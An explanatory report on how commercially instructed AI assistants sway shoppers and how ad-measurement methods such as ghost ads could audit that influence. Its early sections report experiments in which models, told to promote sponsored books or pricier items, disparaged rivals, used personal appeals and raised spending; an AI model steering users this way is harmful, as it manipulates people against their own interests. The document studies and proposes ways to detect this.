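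chance of choosing a sponsored book = baseline + β<sub>1</sub>Δ<sub>1</sub> + … + β<sub>11</sub>Δ<sub>11</sub>,

where the baseline depends on the model and the version of the shop. Each Δ is the difference in how often a tactic appeared for sponsored and unsponsored books in that conversation, counted so that a positive number favors the sponsor. Each β is the change in the chance of a sponsored choice that goes with a complete difference, such as caveats on every rival and none on the sponsored book.

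Caveats about rivals had the largest coefficient, at 20.9 points, followed by flat descriptions of rivals at 18.9 and personal appeals at 11.8. Praise had no significant association with choices. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models influenced choices more by playing down the alternatives than by promoting the sponsored book.

There is reason to doubt the result for praise, because nearly every conversation praised the sponsored book lavishly, leaving almost none without praise for comparison. Praise could have been essential to the effect and still have shown no association in the regression. The estimates for the other tactics are also imprecise. The interval for caveats runs from 10.9 to 31.0 points and the one for personal appeals from 3.8 to 19.8, so their order could easily be wrong.

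The bigger difficulty is that the models chose their own tactics. Suppose a user asks for a gentle mystery, and the sponsored book happens to be the only one among the five. The model can truthfully warn that the other four are too dark, and the user will probably choose the sponsored book because it fits the request. Sponsored choices would then be more common in conversations with caveats, even if the caveats persuaded nobody. To find out whether caveats cause sponsored choices, researchers would have to assign the caveats at random, for example by forbidding them in half of the conversations.

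When the models had to hide their intent, the gap in flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8, and fewer people chose sponsored books. This suggests that flat descriptions may have influenced choices, but the models also used fewer caveats and personal appeals, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered.

### Does an assistant make people spend more?

In the book experiment, a sponsored choice wasn't necessarily a worse one. In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal (2025) tested whether assistants lead people to pay more. They gave each of 265 laboratory participants €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. Participants used ordinary online search, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, or a customized ChatGPT instructed to steer them toward more expensive products within the budget.

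People who used any of the assistants spent more than people who searched, and those who used the customized version spent the most, over €1 more on average. An assistant told one participant who wanted a cheap black T-shirt that a slightly better one "might save you in the long run." Assistant users didn't get higher-rated products for the extra money. They also trusted their tool less and found the task harder than people who searched, so greater trust can't explain the extra spending. Zac and Gal attribute it to warmer language and to recommendations that favored established brands over best sellers.

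Only the customized ChatGPT was a commercial version in the sense used here, because the ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini had no instruction to raise spending. People who chat instead of searching also see different products in a different format, so the effect of the instruction is the difference in spending between users of the customized and ordinary ChatGPT. That difference must be smaller than the one between customized ChatGPT users and searchers, because ordinary ChatGPT users also spent more than searchers.

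The groups were also small, with about 66 people in each. If individual spending typically varied by about €3, an estimated difference of €1 would have a margin of error of about €1 either way. Amazon ratings are also a rough measure of quality, because a buyer who paid €14 for a shirt may judge it more strictly than one who paid €8. The investment experiment avoids that problem because the worse fund was worse for everyone.

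A language model can make a product sound better than it is even without commercial instructions. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had 70 people read either original customer reviews of products such as headsets and radios or a language model's summaries of those reviews. People said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading an original, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*. The university and the paper both describe this as people being 32% more likely to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, or 62% in relative terms.

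That large effect applies only to unusual summaries, because the researchers picked examples with extreme changes in tone, such as a negative review that became a positive summary. Their earlier analysis, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), found that this happened in only 1.4% to 2.2% of summaries of Amazon reviews, depending on the model. If 2% of summaries raise the chance of buying by 32 percentage points, the average increase across all summaries is about 0.6 points. Even that may be too high, because it ignores changes in the other direction, and the most common change was from positive to neutral.

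The models were small or old, nobody spent any money, and no sponsor was involved. Still, the experiment shows that a change of tone can greatly affect what people say they would buy. A seller who could choose which reviews got flattering summaries wouldn't need to rely on the 2%.

### From the experiment to a real shop

The researchers in these experiments instructed the models to promote sponsored books, so the results show how an assistant can affect people's choices, not what any company's assistant does now. The experiments also didn't test influence that a model learns from training on clicks or purchases, which might involve different tactics and have a much smaller effect.

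The participants' situation made them easier to sway than ordinary shoppers. They earned $2 for a task that took about 11 minutes, so they had some reason to finish quickly by accepting the first plausible suggestion. The book was free to them, and the researchers asked them not to look up other information about it. Someone spending $1,200 on a mattress can read reviews elsewhere, ask a friend, or wait a month.

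Participants also had to choose a book, whereas most real shopping conversations probably end without a sale. If 3% of conversations end in a purchase and a persuading assistant moves 34 of every 100 buyers to the sponsored product, the sponsor gains about one sale per hundred conversations. That could be worth a lot of money to a large seller, but it is far harder to detect than a jump from 27% to 61%.

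Other features of the experiment may have made the effect smaller than it would be in practice. Real advertisers choose whom to target, and OpenAI's auction favors ads that suit the conversation, so a sponsored product would often be a better match than a randomly chosen book. Real users also return to the same assistant many times, while the experiment lasted only one session. Salvi and colleagues point out that repeated use could build trust and strengthen the effect, or make people more skeptical and weaken it.

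Measurements from real online stores show much smaller effects. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports that the effect of generative AI tools on sales ranged from none detectable to a 16.3% increase, with the largest gains in customer service and search. Sales rose mainly because more people bought, not because they spent more per purchase, and the four tools that worked brought in about $5 a year per consumer. None of this was a test of sponsored answers, and the figures measure total sales, whereas Salvi and colleagues' book experiment measured which product people picked. An assistant that moved a third of a store's buyers from one brand to another could leave the store's total sales unchanged.

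## How do advertisers find out what an ad caused?

Advertisers find out what an ad caused by withholding it from a randomly chosen group, the holdout, and comparing what that group does afterward with what the other eligible people do. This is difficult because an ad reaches only some of the people eligible to see it, and advertisers can't tell from the holdout alone which of its members the ad would have reached. Most refinements to the basic experiment are ways of identifying those people.

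*Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2016) uses an imagined campaign to illustrate the problem. Christian Louboutin, a maker of expensive women's shoes, wants more people to visit its website. An ad platform randomly assigns each user either to a treated group, which is eligible to see the shoe ad, or to a holdout, which isn't. Whether an eligible user sees the ad depends on which pages they open, how much other advertisers bid for the space on those pages, and whether the platform's software classifies them as a likely customer, so the users who see it aren't a random sample of the treated group.

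The treated users who see the ad therefore browse more than average, and the platform picked many of them because they seemed interested in shoes. An advertiser who compared them with the whole holdout would credit the ad with differences that existed before it ran.

### Comparing everyone with everyone

The simplest fair comparison, called intention-to-treat, is between the average outcome of everyone in the treated group and that of everyone in the holdout, regardless of who saw the ad.

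The drawback is noise from people who never saw the ad. Suppose each group has 100,000 users and the ad reaches 3,000 of the treated ones, raising the share of them who visit Louboutin's site from 10% to 12%. The ad has gained 60 visitors. If 5% of the other 97,000 visit the site anyway, chance alone will typically make the number of visitors among them differ by about 100 from the number among their counterparts in the holdout, which is enough to hide the gain of 60. Among the 3,000 people the ad reached and their counterparts, chance variation is only about 24 visitors, so the same gain would stand out.

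More generally, if the ad reaches a share p of the treated group, then

intention-to-treat difference = p × (difference among people reached) + (1 − p) × (difference among people not reached).

The last difference is zero on average, but in any real sample it adds random noise to the result. If purchases vary equally among people reached and not reached, the full comparison needs about 1/p times as many users to be equally precise. Johnson and colleagues note that p can be 3% or less when the eligible users are everyone online during the campaign, and the full comparison would then need at least 33 times as many users. According to Google's *A Revolution in Measuring Ad Effectiveness*, identifying the people an ad would have reached can make an estimate up to 50 times more precise. By the same rule, a 50-fold gain would correspond to an ad that reaches 2% of users.

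### Charity ads in the holdout

The platform can identify which holdout users would have seen the shoe ad by showing them a different ad in its place, such as one for a sea turtle charity. The experimenter can then compare the holdout users who saw the charity ad with the other users who saw the shoe ad, and leave out everyone else.

The charity ad also shows when the shoe ad would have first appeared, so the experimenter can discard purchases made before then, which the ad can't have caused. *When Less Is More* reports an experiment that used both steps on 3 million Yahoo users, all past customers of one retailer, and found that the retailer's ads raised sales by 3.6%. Control ads let the researchers remove about half of the sales data from the campaign period, which made the estimate 31% more precise, as if the experiment had included 5.3 million users.

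However, someone has to pay for the charity ads shown to the holdout group. If 30% of users are in that group and the charity ads cost as much as the real ones, the experiment adds 30/70, or 43%, to the cost of the campaign. The advertiser, the platform and the charity also have to agree on the details, and small mistakes in setting up the two campaigns can ruin the comparison.

A more serious problem arose when platforms began choosing an audience for each ad. If an advertiser buys a number of views among women in Paris, for example, the platform can deliver the shoe ad and the turtle ad in the same way. But many advertisers pay for clicks or sales, and the platform's software then learns who responds to each ad. It shows the shoe ad to people who read about fashion and the turtle ad to people who read about nature. Fashion readers buy more Louboutin shoes even without an ad, so comparing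 the two audiences would make the shoe ad look more effective than it is. When Johnson and colleagues wrote, about two thirds of spending on online display ads went to campaigns optimized this way.

Google partly fixed this by putting both ads in one campaign and disguising them so that the optimizing software treated them as a single ad. This made the audiences alike, but the software now targeted people who would click on either ad. The experiment therefore measured the effect of shoe ads on a mixture of shoe lovers and turtle lovers, not on the audience a shoe company would choose.

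### Ghost ads

Platforms use ghost ads to identify the same people without showing them a substitute. When a holdout user opens a page with space for an ad, the platform runs its usual auction without the shoe ad and shows the winner. It also runs a simulated auction that includes the shoe ad. If the shoe ad wins the simulation, the platform logs a ghost ad, which is a record that this user would have seen the shoe ad at that moment.

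This removes the cost of charity ads, because other advertisers pay for the space as usual. It also solves the problem of different audiences, because the software evaluates the same shoe ad for both groups and so picks out fashion readers in the holdout just as in the treated group.

The holdout group also sees what would have appeared if Louboutin had not advertised. Sometimes that is an ad for a rival shoe company, which may win over a customer. An ad works partly by keeping rivals out of the space, and a ghost-ad experiment measures this. A comparison with charity ads leaves it out, because a charity ad keeps rivals out too.

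The groups can stop matching after the first ad, because some platforms adjust delivery to each user's behavior during the campaign. Suppose a treated user visits Louboutin's site because she saw the shoe ad, and the platform responds by showing her more shoe ads. Her counterpart in the holdout saw no shoe ad and made no visit, so the simulated auctions record fewer ghost ads for that user. No improvement in the simulation could fix this, because nobody can know which holdout users would have responded to an ad they never saw.

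The first exposure remains comparable because the platform has neither shown nor withheld the ad before then, so it has the same information about both users and would treat them alike. An experimenter can therefore include everyone from their first ad or ghost ad onward and compare all their later purchases. But the experimenter can't compare people who saw ten ads with people who had ten ghost ads. The treated users may have reached ten because the early ads worked on them, while the holdout users must have reached ten for other reasons.

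### Predicted ghost ads

Google could not use plain ghost ads on its network of outside websites because those websites can refuse an ad that Google's platform proposes, for instance because the bid is below a secret minimum price or the site blocks that advertiser. Google can see which ads were refused in the treated group, but its platform never proposes the shoe ad for the holdout group, so Google can't tell which sites would have refused it. Google would then record ghost ads for some people whom the shoe ad could not have reached.

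Johnson and colleagues solve this by making the same prediction for both groups. Before the real auction, the platform runs a simulated one that includes the shoe ad, whichever group the user is in. If the shoe ad wins the simulation, the platform logs a predicted ghost ad. The platform then runs the real auction, leaving out the shoe ad for holdout users.

The prediction doesn't depend on the user's group, so the users with at least one predicted ghost ad are comparable across groups. Call the difference in their average outcomes D, and let s be the share of these users in the treated group who actually saw the ad. For the remaining share, 1 − s, the ad never appeared and so had no effect. That gives

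D = s × (effect on people who saw the ad) + (1 − s) × 0,

and therefore

effect on people who saw the ad = D ÷ s.

Johnson and colleagues call it a frequent misconception that experimenters can skip the division and compare the treated users who saw the ad with the holdout users who had a predicted ghost ad. In their example, the system predicts too many exposures, so the experimenter compares 1,000 treated users with 1,100 holdout users.

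Comparing only the treated users who saw the ad with the whole control group can hide a real effect, as some invented numbers show. Suppose each group has 1,100 users with a predicted ghost ad, and 100 of them are reading fashion sites that refuse Louboutin's ads. These readers love shoes, and 32 of the 100 visit Louboutin's site anyway. Of the other 1,000, 100 would visit without the ad and 120 visit after seeing it. The mistaken comparison is between 120 visitors out of 1,000 treated users and 132 out of 1,100 control users. Both rates are 12%, so the ad appears to have done nothing. The correct comparison includes all 1,100 treated users, of whom 152 visit. The difference in visit rates, D, is then 20/1,100, or about 1.8 percentage points, and the share of treated users who saw the ad, s, is 1,000/1,100. Dividing D by s gives the true effect of 2 percentage points.

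The system can also fail to predict an ad that does appear, as happened when experiments overlapped. Suppose a user is in the treated group for Louboutin but in the holdout for IKEA. IKEA's ad wins the simulated auction, so the platform logs nothing for Louboutin. The real auction leaves out IKEA, and the user sees Louboutin's ad. The formula doesn't measure the ad's effect on such users, because they have no predicted ghost ad. Google addressed this by running a separate simulated auction for each campaign.

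### Did ads that follow shoppers around work?

Johnson and colleagues tried the method on retargeting, which shows people ads for products they have already looked at. Its value was in doubt. Many people who see these ads go on to buy, but someone who has just put a jacket in an online shopping cart may well buy it without a reminder. The ads might even put some people off by making it obvious that a company is tracking them.

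The experiment ran for two weeks in winter 2014 with an unnamed online seller of clothing and sporting goods. The ads went to people who had looked at a product on the seller's site in the previous 30 days and showed them the products they had viewed. The seller spent $30,500. Google's system predicted exposure for 566,377 users, of whom 70% were in the treated group and 30% in the holdout.

Johnson and colleagues reported in the *Journal of Marketing Research* in 2017 that the ads raised website visits by 17.2% and purchases by 10.5%. Their 2016 draft has the same figure for visits but slightly different ones for purchases. The underlying totals shown here come from that draft, with the holdout group's totals scaled up to match the larger treated group.

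| After the first predicted ad | Treated group | Holdout, scaled up | Difference | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who visited the site | 90,841 | 71,780 | 19,061 | 26.6% |
| Visits | 426,984 | 364,228 | 62,756 | 17.2% |
| People who bought | 9,409 | 8,393 | 1,016 | 12.1% |
| Purchases | 10,606 | 9,474 | 1,132 | 12.0% |
| Sales | $1,124,140 | $1,014,447 | $109,693 | 10.8% |

The draft's totals show that attribution would have greatly overstated the ads' effect. It would have credited them with all 9,409 people who bought after a predicted ad, at a cost of about $3 each. The experiment estimated that the ads gained about 1,016 buyers, at about $30 each, so nearly nine in ten of the buyers would have bought anyway. The campaign still brought in $109,693 in extra sales, so it made money if the seller kept more than about 28 cents of each extra dollar after paying for the goods.

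The lift in sales, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 17%, is less certain than the lift in visits. The method was still far more precise than an intention-to-treat comparison of the same experiment, which put the gain in sales at $265,165, plus or minus about $258,000. For the outcomes in the table, the intention-to-treat estimates had about 6 to 17 times the variance of the method's estimates.

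The system's predictions were also accurate. Of the treated users with a predicted ghost ad, 99.9% saw a real one, so dividing by s barely changed the estimates. The system missed 3.2% of the people who saw the ads, but these people saw an average of only 1.5 ads each, compared with 20.2 for the others. The first predicted ads were similar in both groups, including in the websites they appeared on and their estimated chance of a click. Later predicted ads differed significantly between the groups, as the researchers expected, partly because anyone who bought something dropped out of the campaign.

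Two features of the experiment probably made the measured gains too small. Google recognized users by cookies, small files stored in a browser, and each device had its own. Someone who saw the ad on a phone and bought on a laptop would look like two people, possibly in different groups. The campaign had also started before the experiment, so some people in the holdout had already seen the ads. The results therefore measure only the effect of two more weeks of ads, which may be less than the effect of the whole campaign.

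### Whom Facebook counts

Facebook's lift tests use the same kind of holdout but count more people. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) explains that to be eligible for measurement, a user must belong to the advertiser's target audience, and the ad must have entered at least one auction to appear to that user, whether or not it won. The tests therefore exclude people who never opened Facebook during the campaign but include those for whom the ad lost every auction it entered.

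For a holdout user, the ad stays in the auction until the last step. If it wins, Facebook removes it and shows the ad that came second. Facebook then makes an intention-to-treat comparison among all eligible users, which doesn't require predicting who would have seen the ad.

This adds some noise, but much less than comparing everyone online would. In the median experiment that Gordon and colleagues studied, 77% of eligible treated users saw the ad. Dividing the difference between the groups by that share gives the effect on people who saw it. For example, if the difference is 0.154 percentage points, the effect is 0.154 ÷ 0.77 = 0.2 points. The division increases the margin of error by the same factor, so it doesn't make the estimate more precise.

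Gordon and colleagues then express the effect as a percentage:

lift = effect ÷ (purchase rate of people who saw the ad − effect).

Lift is the ad's effect divided by the rate at which the same people would have bought without the ad. If 2.2% of those who saw the ad bought and the effect was 0.2 percentage points, then 2.0% would have bought anyway, and the lift is 0.2 ÷ 2.0, or 10%.

The study covered 663 large US experiments that began between November 2019 and March 2020. The median experiment lasted 30 days and included over 7 million users, about a tenth of them in the holdout. The median lift was 29% for early steps such as viewing a product page, 18% for middle steps such as adding a product to a cart, and 5% for final steps such as buying. An advertiser who measured only page views would therefore overestimate the ads' effect on sales. These advertisers had chosen to run experiments,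 and their campaigns were large, so typical lifts may differ elsewhere.

Facebook can also identify people more reliably because its users log in with one account on all their devices, so a person normally stays in one group. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company, now Meta, assigns users by combining their account identifier with a random number created for each test and scrambling the result. This makes the groups in one test unrelated to those in another. Meta counts only purchases that follow a user's first opportunity to see the ad, much as Google counted them from the first predicted ghost ad.

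### Testing one ad against another

Meta also sells a similar-looking test, called an A/B test, that compares two ads instead of measuring what one ad caused. Meta again divides users at random, but one group can see ad A and the other ad B, with no holdout. Its software then looks for the best audience for each ad, as it would for the shoe ad and the turtle ad. If ad B does better, it may be the better ad, or the software may have found better customers for it.

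To check how often the audiences differed, Burtch and colleagues compared up to 86 characteristics of users, including age, gender and 72 numbers that Meta's software uses to summarize a person's interests. In 3,204 lift tests, 5% of the differences between the groups were statistically significant, which is what chance alone would produce. In 181,890 A/B tests, 25% of the differences were statistically significant.

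They also report that 0.16% of differences in lift tests were larger than 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 22% in A/B tests. Part of this gap is an artifact of sample size. The lift tests averaged millions of users, while some A/B tests contributed as few as 30 ad views per group to the analysis. In samples that small, differences above 0.2 are common even between identical audiences. The comparison of 25% with 5% is better evidence that the audiences differed.

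Careful settings can reduce the problem. Burtch and colleagues looked for A/B tests in which both ads had the same target audience, budget and bids, used a single still image, aimed to reach many people instead of producing clicks or sales, and were rarely shown to the same person twice. Only three tests in the sample qualified, and those showed no sign that the two ads reached different kinds of people. Seventeen older tests gave similar results. This is encouraging, but twenty tests are too few to show that the settings always work, and the researchers say that balance is never guaranteed. Four of the five researchers work for Meta, and outsiders can check only whether the groups match on age and gender.

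Even a balanced A/B test can't show what either ad caused, because it counts only purchases that Meta attributes to an ad and has no holdout group to compare them with. Burtch and colleagues argue that the test is still useful to an advertiser who wants to know which campaign will perform better in practice, including any effect of the audience each one reaches. But someone who wants to know how an ad's words or pictures affected people needs a different design.

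### Surveys and regions

Some ads aim to change what people think of a brand, which purchase records don't show. Platforms measure the effect of these ads with brand-lift surveys. Google's *About Brand Lift* describes asking YouTube viewers, before a video starts, questions such as whether they remember an ad or would consider a brand. Google compares the answers of people who saw the ad with those of people who were eligible to see it but didn't.

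The comparison is fair only if chance decided who missed the ad. Even then, the survey will show a lift without any change in opinion if the ad makes fans of the brand more willing to respond. And someone who says they would consider a brand may never buy it.

Regional tests take the opposite approach and follow no individuals at all. Vaver and Koehler, in *Measuring Ad Effectiveness Using Geo Experiments*, describe how Google divides a country into areas, such as the 210 television market areas of the United States, and randomly chooses the areas where the advertising will change. The advertiser needs only the total sales and ad spending in each area. The analysis then fits the equation

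sales during the test = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> × earlier sales + β<sub>2</sub> × change in ad spending + error.

The first two terms allow for differences in the size of the areas and for seasonal changes that affect the whole country. β<sub>2</sub> is the revenue gained for each extra dollar of advertising. The method can also measure outcomes other than sales. In one test, Vaver and Koehler counted clicks through to an advertiser's site from both its search ads and the unpaid search results. The advertiser was paying $2.40 per ad click according to Google's reports, but $3 per additional click according to the experiment. About a fifth of the paid clicks had therefore replaced clicks that the advertiser would have received for free.

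Regional tests can include purchases in physical shops, which a platform often can't connect to a particular user. Google's current version accepts offline sales totaled by ZIP code or city, according to Google's *Set up Conversion Lift based on geography*. Regional tests also don't need personal data. *Trimmed Match Design for Randomized Paired Geo Experiments* (2021) links their growing popularity to privacy laws and browser restrictions on tracking, which can make it impossible to properly run experiments on individual users.

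The main weakness of geographic tests is that people travel between areas. Someone who sees an ad at work in one area may buy the shoes near home in another, and if the second area is in the holdout, the sale makes the ad look less effective. People cross between areas less often when the areas are larger, which is one reason Vaver and Koehler advise against using areas as small as postal codes. But using larger areas leaves fewer of them, and a test with 210 areas has far fewer units to average over than one with millions of users.

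## How could the same method be applied to an assistant's answers?

A ghost ad records what a holdout user would have seen, and an assistant can keep the same kind of record for its answers. Before replying, it can draft both a commercial and a neutral answer, show the user one and store the other. The stored draft is the counterfactual answer, the one the other version would have given the same user at the same point. The experimenter can then compare the drafts and limit the analysis to users for whom the two gave different advice.

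No published study seems to have done this with an assistant. The design here adapts predicted ghost ads, and parts of it have precedents. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (Das, Lee and Sinha, 2024) describes how Amazon can test a new way of ordering product photos by also computing the order the customer didn't see, then concentrating on the visits where the two orders differ. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) proposes storing chatbot answers that users weren't shown, but to study features such as tone, not sponsorship.

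### Drafting both answers

The experiment would run as follows:

1. A computer randomly assigns each account to the commercial version or to the holdout.
2. Whenever a user asks something that could lead to a purchase, the system drafts a commercial and a neutral answer from the same conversation history.
3. A program that has no information about the user's group checks which brands the drafts recommend. If the brands differ, it flags the user.
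4. A flagged user gets the draft for their group, and that version writes all their later answers.
5. The experimenter counts purchases in both groups from each user's first flag onward.

Assigning each account to one version, rather than assigning each answer separately, matters because advice can take days to have an effect. *Deep-learning Causal Retrieval Optimization for Efficient e-commerce Distribution in Pinterest* (2026) describes the alternative, in which Pinterest randomly shows or withholds shopping content on each request within a small holdout. This yields many comparisons from few people, but with an assistant, someone who reads a commercial answer on Monday and a neutral one on Wednesday has seen both versions by the time they buy a mattress on Friday.

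Both groups must get identical text until the first flag, which could be the neutral draft. Suppose each group got its own version from the start. A user asks how to sleep better, and neither draft names a brand, but the commercial one emphasizes good bedding. Some users in the commercial group then ask about premium mattresses. The drafts often disagree on that question, so the program flags these users. Similar users in the holdout never ask, so the program doesn't flag them. The flagged users in the two groups would then be different kinds of people, and comparing their purchases would no longer isolate the effect of the answer.

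An experimenter can avoid this problem by using only each user's first shopping question in a new conversation, because neither version has yet written anything that could affect the question. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, used the same reasoning in an experiment with two sales chatbots on 100 shopping, travel and service websites. Before sending a first message, visitors saw only a greeting, which was the same for both chatbots. Nearly equal shares of visitors then sent a message (8.07% and 8.06%), so it was fair to compare only those who chatted.

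Software companies call this kind of comparison triggered analysis. According to *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018), once a user enters the analysis, all their later activity counts, even on days when the tested change doesn't affect them. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) makes the comparison conditional on a check that the number of users who enter from each group matches the planned split. In the retargeting experiment at Google, Johnson and colleagues planned to put 70% of users in the treated group, and 70.06% of those with a predicted ghost ad were in it. If two groups of a million users each have about 50,000 flagged users, the counts should rarely differ by more than about 600. A larger gap would suggest that the text shown to the two groups had begun to differ too early.

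### Why flags must work in both directions

Language models generate text partly at random, so two drafts from the same version can recommend different brands. An experimenter looking for favoritism might flag only users whose commercial draft recommends the sponsored mattress and whose neutral draft recommends a rival. With that rule, the experimenter would find an effect even if the assistant had no commercial shaping.

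Suppose the "commercial" version is identical to the neutral one, and each recommends the sponsored mattress 30% of the time. Users buy it 5% of the time after a recommendation and 2% of the time otherwise. Under the one-way rule, every flagged user in the commercial group gets the draft that favors the sponsor, and every flagged user in the holdout gets the draft that favors the rival. Because the experiment would measure only the effect of a recommendation, it would show purchase rates of 5% and 2%, a lift of 3 percentage points, even though the company did nothing wrong.

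The remedy is to flag users whenever the drafts differ, regardless of which one favors the sponsor. In the innocent assistant, the neutral draft favors the sponsor in half of the differing pairs. Half of the flagged users in each group therefore get the recommendation, so both groups buy at a rate of 3.5% and the lift is zero.

More generally, let a be the share of users for whom only the commercial draft recommends the sponsored product, and b the share for whom only the neutral draft does. Let g be the gain in purchases that a recommendation causes. If g is the same for both kinds of user, then

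lift among flagged users = g × (a − b) ÷ (a + b).

An innocent assistant has a = b, which makes the lift zero, whereas one-way flags always produce g. The difference a − b is the tilt of the answers. (Pairs in which the drafts recommend two different rivals add only noise to the sponsor's sales, so the experimenter can leave them out, as long as the same rule applies to both groups.)

The experimenter can check the method by drafting the neutral answer twice, treating one draft as if it were commercial, and running the whole procedure on a separate set of users. Apart from chance, the two drafts should favor the sponsor equally often, and the groups that receive them should buy equally often. If they don't, the flags or the records have a fault that would also spoil the real comparison. The check also shows how often neutral drafts differ by chance. If two neutral drafts differ for 2% of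 users and a commercial and a neutral draft differ for 5%, chance could explain a good part of the flags.

Athey and colleagues put these chance differences to use. They treat each pair of drafts as a "micro experiment" on one person. If both drafts come from the same version, chance alone decided which one the user saw. The experimenter compares users who saw the sponsor's draft while a rival's went into storage with users for whom it was the other way round. Pairs that agree drop out, because keeping them would shrink the estimate toward zero. The result is an estimate of g that requires no holdout. Multiplying it by the tilt gives the average effect on all users:

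effect per user = g × (a − b).

A company could therefore estimate its assistant's influence from ordinary traffic by storing one unshown draft for each shopping question and separately measuring the tilt. But this shortcut works least well when the influence is very strong. If a hidden instruction makes the assistant recommend the sponsor to certain users almost every time, their drafts will rarely differ by chance, and Athey and colleagues exclude such users from the estimate. The method also assumes that a recommendation has the same effect on sales whether it arose by chance or from commercial shaping. A commercial version may promote the mattress more forcefully, in which case g would depend on which version wrote the answer.

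When a system chooses among stored candidates with unequal chances, the comparison must weight each user by one divided by their chance of getting the kind of answer they saw. If nobody recorded those chances, the experimenter can rerun the model on the same prompt until that kind of answer has come up a fixed number of times, such as five. If this takes 20 runs, the weight is 20 ÷ 5 = 4, which corresponds to a chance of about 25%. Athey and colleagues prove that this weight is correct on average.

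An auditor could also use the test of whether the reruns are genuine. Among users for whom the reruns recommend the sponsor 30% of the time, about 30% should actually have received that recommendation. A clear mismatch would mean that the model supplied for the audit, or its instructions, differed from what the users had.

### A worked example

Suppose an experiment has 1,000,000 users in each group, and the program flags 5% of them. The numbers are invented, and "purchases" means purchases of the sponsored mattress.

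| | Commercial group | Holdout | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged users | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 |
| Their purchases | 1,300 (2.6%) | 1,000 (2.0%) | 300 |
| Other users | 950,000 | 950,000 | 0 |
| Their purchases | 4,750 (0.5%) | 4,750 (0.5%) | 0 |
| All purchases | 6,050 | 5,750 | 300 |

Flagged users buy more often than others even in the holdout, because they asked for mattress advice. The commercial version raises their purchases by 0.6 percentage points, or 30%.

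To judge whether chance could explain this, the experimenter divides the difference by its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. The result is the t-statistic, and values above about 2 conventionally count as statistically significant. For the flagged users, the standard error is

√(0.026 × 0.974 ÷ 50,000 + 0.020 × 0.980 ÷ 50,000) ≈ 0.00095,

or 0.095 percentage points, which gives a t-statistic of 0.6 ÷ 0.095 ≈ 6.3. The intention-to-treat comparison of everyone has the same 300 extra purchases, but they now amount to only 0.03 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.011. The t-statistic is about 2.8.

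Both comparisons would detect the effect in this example, but the flagged comparison is much more precise. Its 95% interval runs from about 210 to 390 extra purchases, while the interval for the intention-to-treat comparison, which includes all users, runs from about 90 to 510. The intention-to-treat comparison would need about five times as many users to be as precise. If the effect were half as large, the flagged comparison would still detect it, with a t-statistic above 3, but the intention-to-treat comparison would probably miss it.

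With the same numbers, one-way flags would exaggerate the commercial version's effect. Suppose that the commercial draft alone favors the sponsor for 4% of users and the neutral draft alone does so for 1%, and that a recommendation raises the purchase rate from 1.8% to 2.8%. The formula gives a lift of 1 × (4 − 1) ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.6 points, as in the table. One-way flags would cover only the 40,000 users in each group whom the commercial version steered toward the sponsor, which would give 400 extra sales. They would miss the 10,000 in each group whom it happened to steer away, which reduced sales by 100, so the net gain is 300.

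Some users won't get the answer for their group. A safety filter may replace the commercial draft, or someone in the holdout may switch to a second account that is in the commercial group. Dropping these people would bias the result, as it does in advertising, where the treated people who miss an ad are often those for whom another advertiser bid more, according to Chalasani, Buchalter and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual-based Incrementality Measurement in a Digital Ad-Buying Platform*. The experimenter should instead keep every flagged user in their assigned group and calculate

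effect of the commercial answer = (difference in purchase rates between the flagged groups) ÷ (difference in the shares who received the commercial answer).

If 94% of flagged users in the commercial group and 4% in the holdout received the commercial answer, the effect is 0.6 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.67 percentage points, for users whose answer depended on their assignment. *Zero to Hero* (2021) notes that in most online experiments the holdout has no access to the treatment. Its share is then zero, and the formula reduces to the one for predicted ghost ads.

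The correction works only if the experimenter can tell which answers each person received. Someone with a work account in the commercial group and a personal account in the holdout looks like two people, just as shoppers with several devices did in Google's retargeting experiment. If she reads a commercial answer at work and buys the mattress through her personal account, the effect looks smaller than it is.

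### What should the commercial version be compared with?

So far the neutral draft has been the answer the assistant gives without the commercial instruction. Other baselines are possible, and the measured effect depends on which one the experimenter chooses.

| Baseline | What the comparison measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The same model without the commercial instruction | The effect of the instruction | Commercial influence from training |
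| The same assistant with the sponsor chosen at random | How much a product gains from being the sponsor | Pressure to buy more, or to buy expensive products, whoever the sponsor is |
| A twin model trained without the commercial reward | The effect of the commercial training | Any influence that both models share |
| No assistant | The total effect of offering the assistant | Which part of the effect is commercial |

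In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, for example, the persuading chatbot's effect was 41 percentage points compared with random choice but 34 compared with the neutral chatbot. The first figure is larger because it also includes the effect of listing the sponsored book first.

Tannenbaum's experiment shows how a single baseline can mislead. Between May and September 2026, it randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors across the 100 websites to get no chatbot, Javo (a model trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations), or OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the same interface and store data. On 20 sites, another group could chat with human staff. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no chatbot and by 16.9% compared with GPT-5.2. These figures imply that the GPT-5.2 chatbot earned about 6% less than no chatbot (1.100 ÷ 1.169 ≈ 0.94), although the margins of error are wide enough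 that it may have made no difference. A seller who quoted the 16.9% would be comparing Javo with a chatbot that may have reduced revenue.

GPT-5.2 was not a neutral version either, because its instructions included a sales trainer's advice on handling objections and proposing the next step. The comparison therefore measures one selling model's advantage over another, not the effect of selling.

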